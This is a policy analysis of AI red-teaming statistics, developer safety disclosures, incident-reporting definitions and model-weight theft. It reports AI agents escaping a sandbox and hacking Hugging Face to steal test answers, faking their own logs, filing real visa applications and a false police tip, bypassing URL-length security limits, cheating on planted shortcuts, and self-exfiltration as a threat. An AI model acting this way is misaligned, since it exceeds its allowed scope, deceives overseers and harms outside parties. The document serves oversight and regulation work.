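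When testing stops can matter as much. In Gray Swan's competition, several models began to fail more often between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective approach and were reusing it. A developer that stopped at 3,000 attempts would have missed this. A graph of successful attacks against total attempts shows whether testers were still breaking the model when they stopped, but not whether they were finding new flaws or repeating old ones.

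### How much a clean result proves

If testers make *n* attempts, each with the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the probability that they all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When they do all fail, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%. If *p* were any higher, all *n* attempts would fail less than 5% of the time.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*. After 100 failed attempts the true success rate could still be 3%, and after 1,000 it could be 0.3%. At 0.3%, about 300 of every 100,000 attacks would get through.

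This calculation assumes that the tests and future attacks are random samples from the same pool. But attackers drop approaches that fail, share those that work and look for ones the testers never considered. A developer may also learn little more from a thousand variations on one idea than from a single attempt. The bound doesn't apply to techniques that nobody has invented yet.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a warning of this kind to a clean result. OpenAI planted forbidden shortcuts in very difficult hacking tasks to see if its models would cheat. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a substantial attack on the shortcuts in 55.4% of cases, and Astra made none. OpenAI cautioned that the test covered only two planted targets and didn't establish that Astra would respect every limit in the real world.

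### Small success rates over many attempts

More often, some of the red teamers' attempts succeed and others fail. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan competition, in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in spring 2025. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded, a rate of about 3.3%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.967^100, or about 96.5%.

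The competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in 2026 had a similar overall success rate of 3.2% (8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts). Rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

The independence assumption is wrong, though. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 tasks. If they had divided these evenly and every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, about seven tasks should have remained unbroken, but 24 did. Some tasks were probably much harder to break than others, although participants may also have neglected some. An attacker who needs to break one particular task may therefore have a much lower chance of success than the formula gives, while one who learns from each failure may have a higher one.

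The competition also gave attackers advantages they would usually lack. They could see the agent's conversation up to the point of attack and knew which harmful action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

Developers should define the denominator of a success rate as carefully as they define the success count. Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging. Counting only the 67,634 submissions, instead of all attempts, raises the overall success rate from 3.2% to 12.8%, although the number of successes is the same. Zou and colleagues also report an average of 12.7% per user session, which a reader could mistake for the rate per attempt.

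Identical percentages can describe very different risks. OpenAI's card for Astra gives an 8.5% chance that at least one attack succeeds within 15 attempts, on a set of attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. If the attempts were independent, that would be about 0.6% per attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was also 8.5%, but per attempt, which on the same assumption would come to about 74% over 15. The two models faced different attacks, so these numbers don't measure how much safer Astra is, but a report that omitted the number of attempts would make them look the same.

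### How three developers described it in 2026

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is strongest on measurement. The company discloses that it attacked the model without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in its products. It reports how the model's resistance changes as attackers get more attempts, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt. It also used attack programs that were not used to train Astra, which helps show whether the model learned general resistance or only how to handle familiar attacks.

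One of its comparisons favors the new model because it uses a fixed set of attacks that OpenAI built with programs instructed to defeat its earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that those models' lower scores on the set are therefore expected. Building the attacks this way may also explain part of the improvement that OpenAI reports on attempts to get help with hacking, where Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

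OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes internal and external testing for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to bypass its safeguards. The company reran known jailbreaks to check that they no longer worked, then used newer attack programs to look for others. The overview leaves out how many people took part, how long they spent and how many flaws they found.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says in its executive summary that the company had found no "evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable. To interpret this, readers need to know what Anthropic counts as critical and how hard it searched. Less serious jailbreaks could exist without contradicting the statement.

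For the next version, in November, Anthropic reported that the safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests but were as robust as before, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). AISI, METR and Frontier Design had tested the underlying model before release. Changing the safeguards this much makes a retest especially valuable. Anthropic reports other expert exercises in considerable detail. The card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes a biology exercise in which 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, and graders estimated that it would take 15 working days without it. Similar details about the search for jailbreaks would let readers judge the claim about robustness.

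Reflection, a newer developer, relies on public contests to address prompt injection in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report describes Gray Swan's competition, which ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026, and a three-week contest that Reflection is sponsoring with other developers. Participants in the newer contest attack agents running in the software that customers use. Readers learn about the attackers' incentives and the system under attack, but a contest alone doesn't show whether the developer fixed what the attackers found.

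Readers can't rank the three companies from these accounts because OpenAI gives success rates for a model stripped of some safeguards, Anthropic's summary gives a judgment about severity, and Reflection describes a contest. VentureBeat had the same difficulty with 2025 models. It compared Anthropic's claim to have stopped 96% of prompt injections with an outside finding that GPT-5 was vulnerable to about 20% of them, but noted that the metrics and attack methods differed.

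### What outside testers are free to publish

An outside organization can compare models by attacking them all under the same conditions. In July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI did this with four models and estimated what it would cost to reliably get help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Cost is easier to relate to a real attacker's resources than the percentage of attempts that succeed. But the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks could still fail against an attacker who puts in more effort.

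Gray Swan now publishes comparisons too, in a tracker with 17 tests that it launched on December 1. The results vary widely by model. Prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

Gray Swan also tests models privately for the companies it ranks. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the public tests itself, keeps full editorial control over them and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It developed 12 of the 17 tests with Nvidia. The poor score of Nvidia's Nemotron is some evidence against favouritism, but readers should still know about the relationship.

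Private work often gives testers better access in exchange for less freedom to publish, as in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers who work with a developer over a long period can also find more than they would in a short test before a release. OpenAI describes AISI's red teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse as ongoing and not tied to any one launch, and Anthropic says that sustained collaboration helped government testers find more complex flaws. When a system card gives the terms for each outside group, it should include who paid the group and whether the developer could block publication of its findings. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a group stayed silent because it found nothing or because its contract prevented it from speaking.

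### People who find flaws uninvited

Some of the people who find flaws have no contract. Getting around a safeguard usually breaks the product's terms of use, so the company could close the person's account or threaten to sue. Cautious researchers may avoid the work or keep their results to themselves. The threat mainly deters the people most likely to report what they find, because malicious users have no reason to hold back. In 2025 the AI researcher Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued for a channel through which outsiders could report flaws in AI systems, and for legal protection for people who test in good faith.

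Anyone caught attacking a model could claim to be a researcher to gain the protection of a safe harbour, a rule that shields good-faith testers from some legal consequences. The rule can prevent much of this abuse by protecting conduct rather than job titles. It could cover people who leave other users' data alone, collect no more dangerous material than they need to prove a flaw, and report the flaw promptly. A company can promise not to sue, but only legislation can protect a tester from prosecutors or from other companies whose systems the test affected.

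Developers have adopted parts of this idea, mostly by paying for reports of particular kinds of flaws. Anthropic offers rewards for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. OpenAI began a similar programme with GPT-5.5. It called the programme public but accepted researchers only by invitation or application, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT 5.5*. Selecting researchers lets a company vet the people who will handle dangerous material, but it excludes someone who finds a flaw by accident, so a company also needs an open reporting channel.

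A reporting channel works better if both sides agree on what counts as a flaw. Soon after Anthropic launched Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and the company replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a common severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that raters score each jailbreak from zero to three on four measures: how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the method applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The draft is open for comment until December 21, and the group advises against relying on it before then.

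The most important score measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools, including other AI models. This helps a company decide which flaws to fix first, but it also means that one developer's weak safeguards can lower the severity rating of another's failure. A jailbreak that completely defeats a safeguard adds little if a competing model already gives the same help. A developer that adopts the scale should therefore report the number of jailbreaks at every level, including level zero.

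### Whether to publish the methods

Developers have good reason to keep the exact wording of a jailbreak out of a system card, because attackers can copy it within minutes, while the weakness behind it may take weeks to fix. But if the weakness itself is kept secret, other developers can't fix it in their own models, and independent researchers can't check whether a claimed fix works.

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks that succeeded on one model also worked on others. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. Publishing a method that defeats the strongest model therefore endangers the users of nearly every model. For the same reason, a developer that tells nobody about such a method leaves its competitors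 exposed to it.

The organizers of that competition gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on models with openly available weights, and gave the UK and US government institutes the full collection. They released the testing software to the public without most of the attack texts. This protects users better than full publication does, but a developer doesn't automatically receive attacks on a competitor's closed model, even when they would probably work on its own. The government institutes could address this by warning every developer whose model is vulnerable.

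The organizers did publish 95 attacks that worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models. This gave researchers real examples to study but exposed Qwen's users to risk. Anyone can download Qwen's weights, so Alibaba can't fix the copies people already run. For closed models, a developer can usually publish the type of flaw, its severity and whether a fix passed retesting, and send the attack itself privately to people who can act on it.

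## Which events count as reportable incidents

A law that requires AI developers to report incidents has to define in advance what counts as one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025. The paper's own definition covers any event that caused or could have caused real-world harm, and it calls an event that could have caused harm but didn't a near miss.

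Legislators can require developers to report harm, such as an injury or a large financial loss. They can also require reports of what a model did, such as leaving a test environment, even if nobody was harmed. A third option is to require reports of what the developer learned, such as that a new model can help design a weapon. If only harm must be reported, reports are rare and it is fairly easy to decide what counts, but the government learns of a danger only after the damage. Requiring reports of conduct and new knowledge gives earlier warning, but it leads to more reports and more arguments about what qualifies.

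### The definition in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 calls a reportable event a critical safety incident. According to AGORA's copy of the law, four kinds of event qualify:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
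4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Categories 1, 2 and 3 apply only after harm has occurred. A single injury is enough for categories 1 and 3, but category 2 requires more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If an unsupervised agent attacked a bank and did $900 million in damage without hurting anyone, none of these three categories would require the developer to report it. They also wouldn't require a developer to report stolen weights that hadn't yet led to an injury.

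Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) says all three states define the term identically. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois definitions closely track those of the other two states. An event that California's wording misses will therefore probably fall outside the other two laws as well. Only California's law was in effect in July 2026. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 that month, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives its effective date as January 1, 2027, the same day New York's law takes effect.

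California's legislators knew that the law's thresholds were high. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said at an August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met them when the law passed, Mission Local reports.

### The Hugging Face hack under the state definition

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test.

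The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

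The hack injured nobody and the financial loss was limited, so only the fourth category could apply. That category applies only if every part of it is true.

**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought it possible but unproven that the agents had used such techniques against OpenAI. The agents had bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they might simply have used every available means of solving the task. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research later supplied some of this evidence. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. It is hard not to call a false log deceptive, unless the word requires an intention to mislead, and there is no agreed way to establish what a model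 intends.

An agent that subverts controls or monitoring meets this part of the law's definition only if it does so through deception. The agents defeated a control when they left the sandbox, but an agent that escapes through a software flaw does not necessarily deceive anyone. The faked logs fit the definition better than the escape does, because they are deceptive and make monitoring less reliable.

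**The deceptive behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** This wording excludes only tests meant to bring out the deception itself, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment. KQED's description of the law as expressly excluding that kind of test is therefore too broad. Arnold and Llerena consider this requirement arguably met because, as far as they knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company. The exclusion is sensible because, without it, a developer that deliberately tried to make a model deceive its overseers might have to report every successful experiment.

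**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest requirement to meet. The hack fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential consequences of its actions somewhat. But there is a reasonable argument that the hack meets the requirement, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. The fourth category also requires only a demonstration that risk increased, which is possible without a catastrophe.

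The law doesn't specify how large an increase has to be, or how to measure it. Suppose an expert put the chance of a billion-dollar attack by an uncontrolled model in the next year at 1% before the hack and 2% after it. The estimated risk has doubled, but the expert still thinks such an attack is very unlikely. Careful lawyers could disagree about whether that increase is material.

On August 10, the state said the hack "did not meet the threshold", which was defensible on the evidence public that day. METR and Redwood published the account of the faked logs about two weeks later. That evidence makes the case for deception much stronger, and whether the hack met the threshold now depends mostly on how one reads "materially increased catastrophic risk".

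A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reading of the law's purpose, but it doesn't settle whether this hack was reportable. Criminals break into companies of every kind, but this hack was unusual because a developer's own agents carried it out against the developer's wishes.

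Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that officials often need an investigation to find out whether an event meets all these conditions. Reports are meant to give them that information. A developer that is unsure whether its model deceived it can reasonably conclude that it has no duty to report, and then nobody outside the company examines the question.

### OpenAI's proposed change

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

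This wording would cover the Hugging Face hack without requiring a finding of deception or catastrophic risk, which makes it much easier to apply. The word "could" might also bring in some near misses. But it leaves out incidents in which an agent harms only its developer's systems, or harms an outsider without touching confidential information, for example by sending a company false invoices through its public website.

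SB 53 already applies to some unreleased models, since the state's reporting form must include whether an incident involved internal use. But a model counts as a frontier model under the law only if its training used more than 10^26 operations, so a model early in its training may not yet qualify. Extending the law to training would close that gap.

OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and California appears to have left the definition unchanged. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to the definition of "critical safety incident". The annual review could therefore change which companies the law covers without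 anyone having to reconsider which events they must report.

### The European definition

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
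- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

These thresholds are much lower than California's for catastrophic risk. The European definition also covers violations of people's rights, which the American state laws omit. A near miss doesn't qualify, because one of the listed events must have happened. Under the voluntary Code of Practice, companies should also report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including the copying of weights.

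OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face hack, according to Zaheed Kara's GovAI policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The notification doesn't prove that the hack was a serious incident under the Act, since a company may report an uncertain case as a precaution. But OpenAI was willing to notify a regulator about an event that, on California's reading of its own law, it didn't have to report to the state.

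### The federal definitions

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA (October 2026), instead defines a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those policies, controls or measures can be implicit, but the operator must use them to define the task's scope or to ensure human oversight.

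The definition applies during development, evaluation and use, whether or not the agent's actions affect anyone outside the company. It doesn't require harm, deception or catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face hack therefore easily meets the definition. OpenAI had instructed its agents to hack, but only within the test.

The agencies contrast control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, with the established definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The same event can be both, as when Hugging Face suffered a cybersecurity incident and OpenAI had a control incident. An agent could also cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorized payment, moving a machine or contacting strangers.

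The definition covers only "uninstructed" actions, so an action doesn't count if the operator or an adversarial source directed the agent to take it. The agencies give as examples prompt injection and a model in which someone has deliberately planted a hidden trigger. The Hugging Face hack is harder to classify because many of the agents joined after finding messages from other agents. If those messages count as instructions from an adversarial source, an agent that obeyed them might fall outside the definition. The sensible reading, which the agencies could make clearer, is to treat the group as a whole, since nobody outside it directed the attack and the definition allows for several agents acting in one incident.

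In the federal guidance, a near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The term usually means an accident that almost hurt someone. Under the guidance, an agent that escapes from a sandbox has caused a control incident even if it does no damage, and an agent that almost escapes has caused a near miss. Under the 2025 paper's definition, which depends on harm, the agent that escaped without doing damage could be a near miss. People who disagree about whether to report near misses may therefore be thinking of different events.

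California could in principle use the federal definition in its own reporting system. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with federal guidance in place of the state's reporting rules, if the federal standards aim at catastrophic risk and are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose this route would violate California law if it failed to follow the guidance, which is otherwise voluntary. But the control incident definition probably isn't equivalent on its own, because it leaves out harm that people do with a model's help, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

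### New capabilities and harm avoided by luck

Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, as introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026, has the widest definition of a reportable incident. It would apply to models that the Commerce Secretary designates. Developers would have to report when a model attempts to deceive evaluators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems, even if the attempt fails. The bill also covers attempted theft of weights if it had a credible prospect of success.

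Like SB 53, the bill exempts tests designed to produce the behaviour, but it sets more conditions. The test must be the only cause of the behaviour, the model must not be in production use, and the behaviour must not indicate what the model would do in deployment. OpenAI would have trouble using this exemption for the Hugging Face hack, because its test wasn't designed to make agents attack an outside company.

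Developers would also have to report some things that most people wouldn't call incidents, including capabilities that could materially help someone attack important computer systems or build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. They would also have to report evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research, if they have reason to expect serious consequences for security. A developer may discover any of these capabilities in an ordinary test in which nothing goes wrong. A result such as Mythos Preview's completion of AISI's simulated network attack might be enough to require a report.

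Reporting a model's capabilities gives a government time to prepare, and Moran's bill would require a report even if the developer never released the model. But nearly every new frontier model might qualify, because the bill doesn't require the capability to be new or better than that of models already on the market. The safety test reports that developers publish at release would cover much of the same material, so a separate duty to report is most useful when a model stays inside the company for months.

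The bill treats near misses more narrowly and precisely than the federal guidance does. It covers serious harm that was reasonably likely to occur and was prevented only by circumstances unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as a third party's conduct, a user's lack of ability or intent, or "other fortuity".

Suppose an agent finds a password for a power company's control system. The developer's monitor might shut the agent down before it can log in, or the agent might try the password and fail because the power company changed it the day before. Both could be near misses under the federal guidance. The bill's clause on luck covers only the failed login, because a safeguard stopped the agent in the first case. This usefully limits the number of reports, since a developer whose safeguards keep working has less to tell the government than one that was lucky. But a safeguard that works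 only at the last moment can also reveal a weakness, and a developer may be too quick to credit its own monitoring.

The clause also fits cases in which the victim prevented something worse. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to OpenAI's agents. If the attack would otherwise have become a serious danger to public safety, OpenAI couldn't claim that its own controls had prevented that.

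### Visa applications and a prompt injection

Two smaller cases show how much the definitions differ. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a research model had submitted real visa applications to the State Department during a test. The model was supposed to complete a practice copy of the form. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, and the model then used the real form.

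TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* reports that an AI model filed 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. All were incomplete, and the State Department processed none. The department said that nobody had breached its systems.

The second case is hypothetical. A developer is testing an agent, and a prompt injection on a web page causes the agent to send some of the developer's internal files to an outsider. Nobody is injured.

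| Definition | Hugging Face hack | Visa applications | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | No, according to California; arguable on later evidence | No, because nobody was injured and the model didn't deceive its developer | No |
| EU serious incident | Unclear, though OpenAI notified the authorities | Very unlikely | Only if serious harm follows |
| Federal control incident | Yes | Yes, if the filings were "significant" | No, because the agent followed an instruction |
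| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes | Unclear | Probably, if the agent got around safeguards |
| OpenAI's proposal for SB 53 | Yes | No, because the form was public | No, because the files belonged to the developer |

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that the visa filings look a lot like a control incident, since the model was supposed to stay in a practice environment but crossed into a live government process. The main doubt is whether the filings were significant. Anthropic said that these and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact", while the White House called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

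Both descriptions can be accurate, because one concerns the damage and the other the conduct. The federal guidance lets developers consider both when they judge severity, but it leaves a common severity scale for future work, so for now each company has to set its own criteria. The better argument is that the filings were significant, because a model that submits a real government form 20 times has failed to stay inside the test, which is a basic part of its task. The same failure could do real damage on a website that moves money.

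The visa case is also hard to classify under Moran's bill. Anyone can open the form, so the model didn't need unauthorized access, and nothing suggests it was trying to escape oversight. The bill also covers behaviour that otherwise undermines people's ability to control a model reliably. A regulator could apply that phrase to the visa filings or limit it to more deliberate resistance.

Prompt injection is worth separating from control incidents. If an outsider tricked the agent, the developer needs to make it better at rejecting hostile instructions, but if the agent acted without one, the developer needs to find out why it exceeded its task. Combining the two in one set of statistics would make both problems harder to see. Existing cybersecurity rules may also already cover prompt injection.

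But the exclusion could delay reports. A developer that discovers missing files may not know for weeks whether a hidden instruction caused the loss. If it has to report only uninstructed actions, it can wait until it knows the cause. A better rule would require developers to report the event first and let them classify the cause later. The White House seems to want something closer to this. In October its Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that coordinates AI policy, told companies that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It specified no penalties, according to TVN24. Hoefer notes that the unit is looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks as well as control incidents.

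### The case for a wide definition

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and events during training, evaluation and internal use. It points out in its brief that the public learned about the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents had breached.

Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research. A definition that covers only released products would then miss the most capable systems. One of the models involved in the Hugging Face hack, for example, wasn't available to the public.

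The argument for making near misses reportable is partly that they happen more often than serious harm. Suppose that a certain kind of escape leads to serious harm one time in 50. If escapes are independent, the chance that 30 of them cause no serious harm is about 55% (0.98^30). In that case, a government that waited for serious harm would have no reports, while one that collected near misses would have 30 descriptions of how the escape happened. It could identify the common weakness and ask developers to fix it before anyone was hurt.

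More reports can also reduce unnecessary alarm. Hoefer suggests that a large collection of reports would show which events look frightening in tests but rarely progress toward harm. Without one, each new story about an agent leaving its sandbox may seem unprecedented or trivial, depending on who tells it.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine case studies from safety-critical industries and discusses the roles of near-miss reports, mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. The comparison with AI has limits, because a near collision between two aircraft is easier to recognize than an AI agent that almost exceeded its instructions.

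### The costs of a wide definition

The simplest objection is that officials would receive too many reports. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day and breach a limit in one task out of 10,000. The developer would have to file 100 reports every day. An emergency office with a small AI staff couldn't read them all carefully and might miss a serious warning among the trivial ones.

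Anthropic's October disclosures include an example of a trivial case. Search Engine Journal reports that several of the company's models, including Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, used free link-shortening services to get around limits on the length of web addresses. Anthropic had set those limits partly to block injection attacks, so the models bypassed a security measure without being told to. It is much less clear whether each use was a significant action. Reporting every use to the government separately would waste effort, but the pattern is worth knowing about because other developers may rely on the same limit.

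Filing a report needn't be expensive. A report under SB 53 has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The larger costs come from monitoring the agents, investigating what they did and paying lawyers to decide whether an event qualifies. Vague terms increase the legal costs, especially when a company can be penalized for misreading them. "Significant" is workable in voluntary federal guidance, but a company facing fines would want a much clearer test.

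"Deception" is the most troublesome of these terms. One of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, in which it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description. The web page it was working on described no suspect. A person who did this would be lying, but Anthropic said the model appeared to be producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. The text fits either explanation, and a reporting duty shouldn't depend on choosing between them.

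Legislators can avoid much of this difficulty by listing acts that a developer can check in its records. A law could require a report when an agent changes or deletes a log, uses a password nobody gave it, or acts on an outside system that isn't part of its task. Investigators would still have to interpret some cases, but they wouldn't need to know what the model intended. The list would also need regular revision, because agents will cause trouble in ways nobody has thought of. Arnold and Llerena therefore want to give a regulator limited power to refine the definition.

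A wide reporting duty may also discourage companies from looking for problems, since a developer can keep its numbers low by monitoring less. The public might then mistake a poorly monitored company for a safe one. KQED warned in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that silence from the others didn't mean they had none. Meta and Google disclosed incidents in the following months. Officials should be careful about ranking developers by the number of reports. A wide duty works better if the law also sets a minimum standard for monitoring.

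Candid reports can also expose a developer to lawsuits. Hoefer notes that an account of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

These objections are stronger against a rule that treats all events alike than against wide reporting in general. Arnold and Llerena suggest light requirements for a broad range of events and more demanding ones for a narrower group. They would also let companies combine and anonymize some reports. Under such a system, Anthropic could describe the link-shortening once in a periodic summary and state how often it happened. It would report the visa applications individually, because the model acted on a live government system. OpenAI would have to give a full account of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, even if it could show that no agent had deceived it and nobody had suffered lasting harm.

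## Stolen, copied and leaked models

Someone who steals a model makes a copy, and the original keeps running, so the developer may not notice for months. People also call a model "stolen" when nobody has touched its weights, for example when a competitor trains its own model on the model's answers. Six kinds of event are worth distinguishing, because they give the taker different things and the developer can reverse only some of them.

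| Event | What the taker gains | Whether the developer can undo it | How the developer might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights by outsiders | The whole model, to run and alter at will | No | Strange logins, large outgoing transfers |
| Theft of weights by insiders | The same, often with the knowledge needed to run it | Rarely, if police seize every copy in time | File-transfer records, since the logins look normal |
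| Exfiltration by the model itself | A copy that runs outside the developer's control | Only by finding and deleting every copy | Agent logs, large outgoing transfers |
| Unintended release | The whole model, for anyone who downloads it | No, once strangers have it | Often from outsiders who find the files online |
| Copying through the public interface | An imitation of the model's behaviour, or a small part of its weights | No, though closing accounts stops further copying | Patterns across many accounts |
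| Unauthorized use | Use of the model while access lasts | Mostly, by cutting off access | Account and usage records |

### Theft by outsiders and insiders

Because model weights are large files, a developer can make theft slower and easier to catch by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes. Copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, copying would take more than 18 days, or just under five if the thief first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size.

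The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code of Practice covering the most capable models, defines a non-state outside attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend on one operation. A traffic cap won't stop such a group, but it gives the developer time to notice them. A government's spies may have far more money and time.

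AI companies may not tell the public about a break-in. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told their staff and board in April 2023, but they did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

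They may have been right, but for more than a year nobody outside the company could check their judgment. The same flaw might have let someone into another developer's systems.

Insiders are harder to catch because they have a legitimate reason to open the files. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. He copied material into a notes application on his work laptop and converted it to PDF files, which helped him get past Google's checks. Google discovered the uploads only in December 2023, about 19 months later. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

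Ding's files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres and contained no model weights. They could help a competitor train its own models but not run Google's. A reporting duty limited to weights would have covered neither his case nor the OpenAI intrusion. That limit is defensible because trade-secret law already deals with stolen designs, and a thief needs a great deal of money and computing power to turn a design into a dangerous model, but only enough hardware to run stolen weights.

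### Exfiltration by a model

A model that copies its own weights to an outside computer could keep running after the developer shuts down the original. The European Commission calls this copying self-exfiltration and classes it as an insider threat, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. The classification makes sense because a model working as an agent inside the company may have passwords and access that no outsider has.

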